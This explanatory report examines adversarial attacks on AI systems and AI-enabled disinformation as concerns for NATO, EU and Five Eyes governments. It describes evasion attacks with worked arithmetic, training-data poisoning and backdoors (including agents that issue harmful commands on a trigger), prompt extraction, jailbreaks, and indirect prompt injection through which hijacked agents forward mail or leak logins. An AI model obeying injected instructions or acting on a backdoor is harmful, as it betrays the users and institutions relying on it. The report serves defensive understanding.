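# Adversarial AI and disinformation resilience as a concern for allied governments

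## What are the two threats, and why do allied governments treat them together?

Defence ministries use "adversarial AI" to mean an opponent's deliberate corruption or deception of AI systems, though officials often stretch the term to cover the opponent's own use of AI. Disinformation resilience is a society's capacity to withstand organised deception, keep working and recover. Allied governments worry about both at once because they increasingly rely on AI to sort intelligence and support military decisions, which gives hostile states a reason to interfere with it. The same states can also use AI to produce convincing falsehoods for the publics those governments answer to.

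The allied governments are the members of NATO, the European Union and the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), along with partners such as Japan and Ukraine that share warnings and responses with them. Most EU states belong to NATO, as do three of the Five Eyes. Australia and New Zealand are not members but work with the alliance.

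### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

A trained model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples rather than from rules that someone wrote down. Its developers supply training data, such as labelled photographs of vehicles or a large part of the public web, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. A model trained to recognise tanks therefore relies on whatever statistical regularities separated tanks from lorries in the photographs, and these may be quite unlike the features a soldier would look for. This difference is one reason attacks on AI are possible.

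A language model is a model trained on text to produce text. People direct it with a prompt, which includes the request they type and any documents they attach. An AI agent is a model with tools that let it send messages or run code. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* describes agents as relying on large language models to reason, plan, decide and act without a human stepping in. The difference between a chatbot and an agent matters for security because a user may still catch a misled chatbot's bad answer, but a misled agent may send a file before anyone notices.

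An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to cause an AI system to make mistakes, leak information or obey the wrong person. The attacker may tamper with the training data, the inputs or the instructions that reach a language model. Fog that hides a missile launcher from an image-recognition system causes a malfunction, but a crew that paints the launcher in a pattern designed to defeat the system is attacking it, because the crew intends the failure.

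Disinformation is false or misleading content spread to deceive, while misinformation is the same sort of content spread without that intent. NATO (2025) complains that people now use "disinformation" as a label for any opinion that contradicts their own, and that the word no longer describes the real problem, which is manipulation. The EU prefers the term foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). In its March 2026 report on FIMI, the EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS, 2026), defines it as a "mostly non-illegal" pattern of behaviour that could harm a country's values, procedures and political processes. The behaviour is manipulative, intentional and coordinated, and those responsible may be state or non-state actors.

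Under that definition, content can be true and still be part of FIMI. A foreign service that runs a thousand fake accounts to push an accurate story is engaged in FIMI, but a citizen who sincerely repeats a lie is not. Most of the conduct the definition covers is lawful, so governments often cannot simply prosecute it.

Suppose an air force uses AI to find launchers in satellite pictures. An opponent who disguises the launchers so that the software misses them has attacked an AI system, and the public may never hear of it. If the opponent instead generates a video of an allied missile hitting a hospital, the AI has worked as intended and the target is human. Engineers can test the launcher-finding software on thousands of disguised images, count the misses and retrain it. They have no access to the model that made the hospital video, so the defence has to work through the channels that carry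 it, the people who run the operation or the audience. It is also harder to count how many viewers the video misled, or to measure what they did as a result.

Some operations involve both threats. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, asserts in the foreword to the EEAS report that operators are "grooming" language models by flooding the internet with falsehoods, so that the models repeat them to users. This would be an attack on AI systems with the public as its final target. She gives no figure in the foreword for how well it works.

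For both threats, resilience means roughly the ability of a system or a society to resist an attack, keep working and recover. This shared term probably helps explain why the two subjects fit so easily into one policy document.

### How NATO joined the two

NATO defence ministers endorsed the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021. Most of the published summary covers the adoption of AI and six principles for using it responsibly, including lawfulness, reliability and clear human accountability. A short passage titled "Minimising Interference in Allied AI" deals with hostile action. NATO expected some states and other groups to exploit defects or limitations in allied AI, and said the allies must strive to protect it from manipulation and sabotage. It recommended security certification, with audits to "stress-test" systems. In the same passage, NATO said hostile actors might also use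 disinformation to make allied societies distrust the military use of AI. The allies would try to prevent and counter this, using strategic communications (official messaging planned in support of policy) where appropriate.

The disinformation in that passage is about AI but doesn't have to be made with it. It resembles a technical exploit in its result for the defender, since a targeting aid that a parliament withdraws after a smear campaign is as unavailable as one that an intruder has disabled. The 2021 summary covers attackers' own use of AI elsewhere, in a general aim to safeguard against "malicious use".

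Allied leaders endorsed the revised version at their Washington summit in July 2024. Generative AI, which produces text, images and sound on request, had become widely available since the previous version. In the new summary, NATO put both threats under one heading, promising to minimise "adversarial interference" (attacks on AI) and to protect against "the adversarial use of AI" (attacks with AI). The text under that heading, however, mentions no technical attacks on AI systems. One paragraph covers safety and international norms, and another calls for foresight. The weightiest concerns disinformation, gendered narratives and abuse, and AI-enabled information operations, which NATO feared might affect elections, divide the alliance, demoralise societies and armed forces in wartime and lower trust in institutions.

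NATO (2024) stressed in its press release that its 2024 strategy identified AI-enabled disinformation as a concern "for the first time". *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (Breaking Defense, 2024) compared the summaries of the 2021 and 2024 strategies and found the later treatment of disinformation more detailed and more dire. That is fair, but NATO's concern had also changed, from disinformation that would turn people against military AI to disinformation that AI would help to make.

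In the 2024 summary, what remains of the technical side is mainly testing. NATO wanted an alliance-wide arrangement for testing and validating AI, built on the test centres of DIANA, its accelerator for defence start-ups. The stated purpose is to check that applications are safe to use and consistent with the six principles. A system could pass such a test and still be defeated by an opponent who had studied it, unless the testers attack it as an opponent would. The full strategy was unpublished when the summary came out, so it may go further on this.

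Three months later, on 18 October 2024, defence ministers endorsed a separate approach to information threats. NATO (2024) defines these as intentional, harmful, manipulative and coordinated activities in the information environment, by states or others, that damage or could damage the alliance. The approach divides the response into four functions: understand; prevent; contain and mitigate; and recover. A hypothetical case shows how these functions fit together. A forged recording circulates in which an allied general appears to admit that a coming exercise is cover for an invasion.

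- **Understand.** Analysts monitor public and commercial data and break the incident down by actor, behaviour, content, degree and effect (NATO's "ABCDE" method). They ask who posted the recording, whether fake accounts pushed it and how far it travelled.
- **Prevent.** Much of this work comes before the forgery. NATO publishes its exercise schedule well in advance, which leaves less room for a story about a secret invasion, and it warns audiences about narratives it expects, a practice known as prebunking. Allies also alert one another early.
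- **Contain and mitigate.** Governments can issue coordinated corrections or publicly name whoever is behind the recording. They can also decide to leave it alone, because NATO regards refusal to engage as the best course in many cases, where an answer would only spread the claim.
- **Recover.** Officials work out which weakness the forgers exploited and change the response for next time.

Little of this document is about AI. NATO warns in one paragraph that AI and deepfakes could further undermine trust in communications. NATO (2024) used stronger language when it announced the public version that December, writing that the scale and sophistication of hostile techniques had reached "unprecedented levels", though this is an official judgement rather than a measurement. Under the approach, defenders also use AI-enabled software to support the monitoring. This use of AI connects the two threats,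 although NATO does not explain how. Software that sorts hostile content must process material that an opponent wrote, and an opponent who learned to mislead the software could hide a campaign from the people watching for it.

### The case for joint treatment, and who speaks for the allies

The main official reason for keeping the subjects together, which predates generative AI, is that NATO classes both disinformation and cyber attacks as "hybrid threats". NATO's *Countering hybrid threats* (2026) describes these as mixing military with non-military and open with covert means, and names Russia and China as states that use them. Since 2025 a single Special Coordinator has been the focal point for all of this work. The current coordinator, Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, is also NATO's assistant secretary general for cyber and digital transformation.

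Disinformation analysts have also borrowed heavily from computer security. The EEAS records incidents in STIX, a data format that security teams devised for sharing information about cyber threats. It also uses the "kill chain" model, which divides an attack into stages so that defenders can look for a way to interrupt each one. A common format lets governments pool their reports of both kinds of attack.

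All this makes a good case for joint intelligence and warning, but a much weaker one for joint remedies, because retraining a model and correcting a false story on television each address only one of the two threats. NATO's committees reflect this division. According to NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026), the Digital Policy Committee leads on AI, and the Committee for Public Diplomacy coordinates work on information threats. Both are under the North Atlantic Council, NATO's principal political decision-making body, in which every ally has a seat.

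Outside NATO, responsibility for the two threats is divided even more sharply. The EEAS speaks for the EU on foreign manipulation, while the Five Eyes countries speak through their cyber agencies on the security of AI systems. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC-NZ, lists six agencies that wrote joint guidance on AI agents: two from the United States and one from each of the other four countries. Even with these organisations in place, NATO holds that the targeted country has the primary responsibility for responding to a hybrid attack.

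The allies also disagree about how much caution AI requires. In *Europeanising NATO* (2026), the International Centre for Defence and Security, an Estonian think tank, argues that the United States has moved away from the consensus of 2021. It contends that competition with China has led Washington to set aside many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy and put speed of adoption first, while European governments concentrate on integrating AI safely and accountably. This is one institute's reading, but if it is right, the text that all the allies endorsed in 2024 may now carry less weight.

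### Aims without a yardstick

NATO has not replaced that text. Its innovation page, updated on 30 November 2026, lists AI strategies from 2021 and July 2024 but no later one. The public summary of the 2024 strategy covers generative AI but not AI agents, on which the Five Eyes agencies issued guidance in May 2026. Meanwhile, the allies have gone ahead with adopting AI. Under a plan their leaders endorsed in 2025, allied forces are to adopt new technological products within 24 months at most, and in *The Ankara Summit Declaration* of July 2026 the leaders announced that they were "adopting powerful AI models". The declaration mentions hybrid threats but does not name disinformation or attacks on AI.

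NATO does not state in any of its public texts on AI or information threats how anyone would know that the defences were working. For an AI system, a measure might be the share of attacks that succeed when the attacker knows the defence. For a society, it might be how long governments take to expose a campaign, or how much the campaign changes what people believe. In the 2021 summary, the allies "strive" to protect their AI and call for "adequate" certification, but they set no threshold for either. The word "measurable" appears only once in the 2024 text, where it describes steps to integrate AI into allied forces. The approach to information threats comes closer, because NATO analysts assess the degree and effect of each hostile operation and NATO also evaluates its own communications. However, it does not set a level of harm or exposure that would count as success.

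The Alliance Digital Strategy of January 2026, a plan for modernising NATO's information technology, comes closest to a scorecard. Its indicators include the percentage of missions that use cloud services, the gains in effectiveness from AI and the number of staff with digital qualifications. One indicator records whether designers have built security and privacy controls into a system, but a system could score well on it without anyone having tried to break in.

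## How can an AI system that a government relies on be attacked?

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), catalogues the known attacks that exploit the way AI models learn from data. It leaves out conventional break-ins, such as stealing a server password. Its taxonomy has one branch for predictive AI, which assigns labels or numbers to its inputs, and another for generative AI.

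In both branches they classify an attack by the attacker's aim and access to the system. The attacker may want to disable the system, make it give wrong answers or extract secrets from it. With generative AI, another possible aim is misuse, which means getting a model to produce something its owner has forbidden. Access ranges from full knowledge of the model ("white-box") to only being able to send it inputs and see its outputs ("black-box").

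Suppose an air force uses an image recogniser on a drone to find missile launchers, an intelligence agency uses a language model to summarise the reports it collects, and a ministry gives its officials an AI agent that reads their email and can send replies. An enemy who recovers a crashed drone may gain white-box access to the recogniser. The same enemy may never be able to query the agency's language model, which runs on a closed network. But the agency gives the model material that the enemy wrote, which is enough access for some attacks.

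### Evasion

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model alone and alters its input, often so slightly that a person would not notice. With white-box access this becomes an optimisation problem. Let x be a picture, written as a list of numbers for the brightness of each pixel, and let y be its correct label. The loss, L, measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker looks for the change d that does the most damage:

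maximise L(x + d, y), where no entry in d is larger than e in either direction

The limit e keeps the alteration small. The attacker leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the picture to increase the loss, which the developer reduced during training by adjusting the model and leaving the pictures unchanged.

A model with four inputs is simple enough to attack by hand. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and reports a launcher if the score is above zero. The original score below is 0.10, so the model reports a launcher. The attacker may change each input by at most 0.1. To lower the score, the attacker reduces the inputs with positive weights and raises those with negative weights.

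| Input | Weight | Original value | Contribution | Altered value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.4 | −0.12 | 0.5 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 4 | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.20 | 0.6 | −0.24 |
| **Score** | | | **0.10** | | **−0.04** |

Each change moves the score by 0.1 times the size of its weight. The sizes add up to 1.4, so the total shift is 0.1 × 1.4 = 0.14, and the system no longer detects the launcher. No single change would have been enough, since the largest shifts the score by only 0.05.

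Real images have far more than four inputs, which helps the attacker. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that the largest possible shift in the score is e times the average size of the weights times the number of inputs. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. If the average weight size stays at 0.35, as in the example, then changing every pixel by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image, can move the score by almost 14. Random speckle of the same strength would typically move it by only about 0.14, because most of the changes cancel out. A model with more inputs might well have smaller weights, but chosen changes would still have a roughly hundredfold advantage over random ones, because that advantage depends on the number of inputs. A recogniser that copes well with dust, rain and camera noise may therefore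 still fail under deliberate attack.

The same researchers tried the method on handwritten digits. The changes were visible, but a person could still read the digits. A linear model that normally confused 3s and 7s in 1.6% of cases got 99% of the altered ones wrong. A neural network misread 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training the network on random noise of the same size barely helped. Its error rate on attacked digits was still 86.2% with one type of noise and 90.4% with another.

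A deep network passes its input through many layers, so it has no single weight for each pixel. The attacker can instead calculate how a slight change in each pixel would affect the loss, and use those figures as if they were weights. Goodfellow and colleagues took this shortcut's success as evidence that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against that explanation. Even for small changes to an image, the networks' responses were markedly nonlinear, and more so in the attacker's direction than in a random one. The four-input arithmetic is therefore exact for a linear model but only a loose guide to why deep ones fail. Vassilev and colleagues point instead to the mismatch between the features models rely on and those people rely on.

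An adversary usually cannot edit the images inside a drone's camera, so it has to change the object being filmed. Researchers have done this with black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs, and with printed spectacle frames that fooled face recognition. Software that must first find an object in a scene is harder to fool, because the pattern has to work at several scales and under changes of distance, angle and light. A pattern meant to hide a launcher from a passing drone would face all of these difficulties, so the attack is plausible but demanding. An adversary might also make a bus look like a launcher to the software, which could lead to a strike on civilians if nobody checked.

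White-box access makes this easier but isn't essential. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box attacks typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. An opponent who cannot query the drone can train a substitute model, devise the attack on that and hope it transfers, as such attacks often do.

Real attackers have often used cruder methods than mathematical optimisation. When researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake login pages) had marked as uncertain, they found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, some by people wearing masks or holding up pictures of someone else. An air force that tested its image-recognition system only against mathematically optimal changes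 could easily fail to check whether a tarpaulin would defeat it.

Evasion also works on text, although the attacker has fewer options, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount as a pixel's brightness can, and the altered text must keep its meaning. An influence operation could still reword its posts to get past monitoring software.

### Poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning happens during training, so the attacker needs a way to get material into the training data. The crudest version makes the model worse at everything, and the model's developers will probably notice when they measure its accuracy. A targeted attack changes the answers only for a few chosen inputs. A backdoor is even harder to find, because the model works normally until an input contains the attacker's trigger.

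In an early backdoor attack on image classifiers, the attackers added a small patch to some of the training pictures and changed the labels on those pictures to a class of their choice. Because the patch always appeared with that label, the model learned to rely on it and afterwards gave the false label to any picture with the patch. Other researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition. If someone had tampered with the drone's training pictures in this way, its recogniser might find every launcher except those with a certain marking. An acceptance test would not reveal the backdoor unless the testers happened to include the marking. However, the enemy would need access to the training data and, later, to the launchers that carry the marking.

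Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. The incidents they list involve systems that kept learning from data supplied by outsiders. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot in 2016 after less than a day of learning from Twitter users. Attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and others submitted altered samples to the VirusTotal malware-scanning service so that it would misclassify a family of ransomware. A drone recogniser that an air force regularly retrains on pictures from the front would be vulnerable to a similar attack, since the enemy can influence what the drone photographs.

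Language models can also be attacked through their training text, because developers collect much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. Propaganda sites may influence models by the same route, though a backdoor is narrower and more deliberate than the general spread of falsehoods. For years researchers assumed that an attacker planting a backdoor would have to control some percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of writing for a large model.

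Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The study was a joint project of the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). At the standard setting, each model received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. These documents paired a trigger phrase with gibberish, so that a successfully poisoned model would write nonsense after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

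One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked on models of every size. The team measured success by how much the trigger raised perplexity, a score for how unpredictable text is. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text, and by the end of training the rise exceeded 200 at every size. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. They still worked on the largest models, which were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If an attacker had needed to control 0.1% of the training text, as previously assumed, poisoning the largest model would have taken roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

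The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage of the training data in two further experiments. In one, the hidden behaviour was a switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers poisoned fine-tuning, a later stage of training in which developers use a smaller set of examples to shape how a model responds. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether that attack succeeded, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

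Gibberish is mild sabotage and easy to notice. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training, so the study does not show whether the backdoor would survive the fine-tuning and safety training that a commercial model goes through. Additional clean training gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Anthropic said in its account of the work that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argued that an attacker's main difficulty is getting a chosen page into the training data at all, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

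A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more dangerous behaviour. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set so that an agent would issue a harmful command on the user's computer in response to a trigger. The backdoor survived the later stages of training, which used clean data. An agent with 4 billion parameters issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for one with 600 million. The larger model's scores on tests of ability were close to those of a clean model, so such tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

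The number of poisoned documents seems to have mattered more here than it did for attacks that produce gibberish. With a different, rare trigger, the attack succeeded on 10.5% of prompts when Hu and colleagues used the full set of poisoned documents, but on only 1.4% when they used 2,500. The second figure is rough because it comes from a single training run. The study shows that a harmful backdoor can survive clean training, at least in small models, but it is not yet known whether 250 documents would be enough to sabotage a ministry's agent.

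Attackers who can reach the fine-tuning data may need to tamper with only a small number of examples. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an experiment with 24,500 fine-tuning examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse requests. Tampering with 2% of the refusal examples, or about 90, created a backdoor that worked on more than 90% of prompts containing the trigger. Developers usually keep this data private, so the attacker would probably have to infiltrate the company or one of the contractors who write the examples.

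Governments seldom train their own large language models and are more likely to adapt one from a supplier. Vassilev and colleagues warn that backdoors in a supplied model can persist when the customer fine-tunes it or adds safety training. The agency's summariser could therefore arrive with a flaw that its own staff did not create. It might produce accurate summaries for months, then garble any report that named a particular army unit.

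### Privacy and extraction

An attacker may want to extract information from a system rather than break it. Most privacy attacks require only that the attacker send queries and study the answers.

These attacks are possible because models keep traces of their training data. Training makes a model's loss small on its training examples, so the model tends to do better on those than on new ones. In a membership inference attack, the attacker measures the loss on a particular record and, if it is unusually low, concludes that the record was in the training set. If an intelligence agency had trained a model on its own files, a foreign service with access to the model might use this attack to find out whether the agency had obtained a certain document. Property inference reveals facts about the training set as a whole. For the drone, it might show what proportion of the training pictures came from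 desert terrain, and so where the air force expected to fight.

Language models sometimes reproduce training text word for word, and larger models are more prone to it. Attackers can recover more of this text when they already know something about it. Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers extracted parts of *New York Times* articles by giving a model one sentence and letting it continue. A system can also leak secrets that were never in its training data if it can look them up, as an office agent with access to a mailbox can. Attackers can also extract the hidden prompts that developers write to instruct a model. For some combinations of model and data, a few fixed queries recovered more than 60% of these prompts.

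In model extraction, an attacker tries to steal the model itself. An attacker cannot copy a model exactly by querying it, according to research that Vassilev and colleagues cite, but may be able to build a substitute that performs about as well. Researchers have also recovered some of the internal structure of commercial language models through queries alone. Attackers often steal a model to prepare for another attack. An enemy with a good copy of the drone's recogniser could develop an evasion attack on the copy in private, with as many attempts as needed.

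### Misuse through prompts

In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the user. The best-known form is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks create a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. Others make the request in a form the safety training didn't cover, such as an uncommon language.

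For the agency's summariser, the likely attacker of this kind is an insider, such as an official who is allowed to see summaries but not the reports behind them. If the model has access to the full reports, the official may be able to get the text just by asking for it. The office agent carries a similar risk, because a user can try to make it use tools in ways that its developers did not intend. The drone is safer from this kind of attack because a plain image recogniser takes no written instructions, but that would change if the air force replaced it with a model that handled both pictures and text.

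### Prompt injection

A third party can attack a language model by hiding instructions in an email, web page or document, which the model follows when it takes in the material. Vassilev and colleagues call this "indirect" prompt injection, to distinguish it from attacks by the user. The attacker does not need access to the model, only control of something it will later process.

The weakness comes from how applications feed text to a language model. When an official asks for a summary of a report, the application joins the developer's standing instructions, the official's request and the report into a single text. The model receives this text as one sequence of tokens and predicts what follows, one token at a time. A developer can label the report as untrusted, but the label is only more text in the same sequence. Nothing in the model's design forces it to treat an instruction from the official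 differently from one in the report.

Vassilev and colleagues see a similar flaw behind prompt injection and SQL injection, an attack on databases. In both cases, data and instructions travel through the same channel. Many websites build database commands in a language called SQL and insert whatever a visitor types into a form. In an SQL injection attack, the visitor types a piece of SQL where the site expects a name, and the database runs it as a command.

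In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C calls it dangerous to compare the two attacks. He accepts that they look alike, and gives the example of a job candidate who hides text in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring model to approve it. But databases distinguish commands from values, so programmers can send the two separately (a "parameterised query") and the database will never run a value as a command. A language model processes everything as tokens and has no such distinction to enforce, so he thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind that SQL injection has.

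David C argues this from how the models work and presents it as a strong possibility rather than a proven fact. Developers can train a model to give priority to its proper instructions, which may make attacks fail more often. But the trained model still follows those instructions only with some probability, and an attacker who can try many wordings needs only one that works. He prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant that outsiders can trick into using its authority for them.

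An AI system that summarises intelligence is exposed to planted instructions because its job is to process what opponents write. A hostile service that expected an agency to collect a document could plant instructions in it to leave out a troop movement or play down another source. In demonstrations, researchers have used injected text to produce false summaries, hide chosen sources, block a system's search function and slow a system down with pointless tasks. A false summary may do the most harm, because it can read as smoothly as a true one and the analyst who relies on it may never open the original.

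An attack on the office agent can affect what it does as well as what it writes. Vassilev and colleagues describe injections that make an email assistant forward messages to the attacker's inbox, or send copies of the malicious email to everyone in the user's contacts. If those contacts use similar assistants, the attack can spread through a ministry without anyone clicking on a link. The damage depends mainly on the agent's permissions. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. If an agent can read a minister's mail and send messages in the minister's name, its designers would have to assume that anyone who emails the minister could do the same.

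## How do allied governments judge the risk of attacks on AI systems?

Allied governments judge this risk mainly in two ways. Intelligence analysts estimate what hostile actors want to do and can do, and government laboratories attack AI systems to find out how often the attacks work. Reports of real attacks should help check both methods, but few public reports involve government systems.

The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which the UK uses for its national risk register, treats hostile acts separately from other risks. Departments use data, modelling and expert analysis to estimate the likelihood of severe weather or an accident over the next five years. For a terrorist or cyber attack, they look only two years ahead and balance the attacker's intent against their capability. They express the result in a fixed set of probability words.

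### What "highly likely" means

*Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out those words, known as the Probability Yardstick. Analysts prefer words because most of their judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. Each term stands for an approximate range of probabilities. For example, "highly likely" means about 80% to 90%. The examples in the table come from *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in May 2025.

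| Term | Approximate probability | Example from the assessment to 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% | None |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% | Attackers fully automate advanced attacks by 2027 |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or stay the same |
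| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% | Capable open-source models make it easier to build similar ones |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% | AI tools give more states and other groups the means to break into systems |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% | Attackers exploit AI systems that organisations connect to their data and equipment |

Readers could easily underrate a "realistic possibility", which is close to an even chance. They could also overrate the combined probability of events that are each described as likely. Suppose analysts thought it highly likely (80–90%) that a foreign service would try to hijack a ministry's email agent, and likely (55–75%) that such an attempt would succeed. The chance of a successful hijacking would then be between 0.80 × 0.55 = 44% and 0.90 × 0.75 = 68%, so the accurate term might be no stronger than "realistic possibility".

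UK analysts also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, depending on how good their information is, how rigorously they have examined it and how quickly the subject is changing. An analyst might write "highly likely" after reading an attacker's plans or after extrapolating from a trend. The office that sets these standards, PHIA (Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment), tells analysts to distinguish between judgements based on information and those based only on assumptions. The NCSC published its assessment to 2027 without confidence ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much evidence supports each "almost certainly".

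### Attackers who use AI get most of the attention

The assessment draws on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and open sources. Pat McFadden, the minister who presented it, said the government was declassifying it, according to Tech Monitor. It covers cyber intrusion but not influence operations. Four of its six key judgements are about attackers who use AI, for example to find software flaws and exploit them before the owner has installed a fix. Another covers both attackers' use of AI and the security of AI systems themselves: developers racing to release products may neglect security, which would let criminals and states misuse compromised or insecure AI systems.

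Only one of the NCSC's key judgements is directly about attacks on AI. The NCSC considered it almost certain that the spread of AI through British technology, particularly critical infrastructure, gives adversaries more to attack. It expected them to exploit this, and listed prompt injection, software flaws and attacks on suppliers as techniques that could already give attackers access to the wider network through an AI system. It did not discuss evasion, so its judgement does not cover cases such as an air force drone failing to recognise a disguised launcher.

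The "almost certain" in that judgement is less informative than it sounds, because connecting a new AI system to a network almost by definition gives attackers another thing to attack. The NCSC did not estimate how often such attacks would succeed or how much harm they would do. In May 2025 it judged that attackers were almost certainly "already using AI" to improve their operations, but its judgement about attacks on AI systems was a forecast that attackers "will almost certainly exploit" weaknesses in those systems.

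The NCSC's later warnings have focused on attackers' use of AI. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) is the AI section of the agency's Annual Review 2026, which covers the year to the end of August. In it, the agency judged AI unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally (roughly 30% on the yardstick) but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency (roughly 85%). The press release, NCSC's *Cyber chief*, had a blunter headline about the UK "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", with no probability word. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, used "likely" in the headline, which would mean 55% to 75% if the journalist's wording followed the yardstick. A newer assessment, NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, extends the projections for AI-enabled threats to 2028.

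In October 2026 the NCSC added a chapter on AI to its research problem book, a collection of questions it wants researchers to work on. The staff who introduced the chapter wrote that the latest models were changing what was possible for both attackers and defenders. A list of open problems can show where officials lack answers, though it isn't a forecast. Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify 'blind spots' in AI security research* describes a similar exercise for another part of the UK government. The researchers reviewed more than 9,100 sources and concluded that methods for verifying the integrity of training data still needed work. That gap matters for poisoning because a buyer who can't verify the data has to trust the supplier.

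The NCSC has also published a paper on attacks against machine learning. According to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*, the agency says machine learning systems offer attackers more openings than traditional software does, partly because developers work fast and reuse many open-source components. The paper gives officials the common vocabulary they need to compare estimates of the threat.

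### The Five Eyes statement of June 2026

On 22 June 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries warned in a joint statement that the most advanced AI models will fundamentally transform cyber attack and defence within months rather than years, according to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird. The agencies said AI lowers the barriers for attackers and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, but could also help defenders find flaws earlier and respond faster.

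The warning reported in iTnews's *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says* is again about attackers who use AI. The measures listed there are mostly ordinary security: expose fewer systems, install fixes sooner, replace obsolete equipment, tighten access and rehearse for a breach. Some would also help against attacks on AI systems, since an agent with few permissions can do little damage when someone hijacks it. But an organisation could follow all the advice and still have a model with a backdoor. The same agencies address attacks on AI more directly in their technical guidance.

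"Months, not years" is also hard to check, because it gives no end date or probability. Three months later, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The fixes may have prevented some attacks. By 2 December, Konkel and DiMolfetta (2026) had reported in *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says* that intruders had recently used AI to penetrate American and Canadian systems. Neither report concerns attacks on AI systems, and the June statement gives no timescale for those.

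### Government tests of AI agents

The best public numbers on attacks against AI systems come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government laboratory within NIST. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Much of its security testing concerns agent hijacking, which is prompt injection against an AI agent. Testers give the agent an ordinary task, such as handling emails, and plant hostile instructions in the material it will read. They count the agent as hijacked if it carries out the attacker's task.

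NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compares three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. It reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. The same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

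NIST's announcement gives the 12-fold ratio without the two rates behind it. Rates of 1% and 12% would fit, as would 8% and 96%, but a ministry would regard the two cases very differently. The testers ran DeepSeek's models on their own machines instead of using the company's online service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The results therefore apply best to an organisation that downloads the model and runs it without extra protection.

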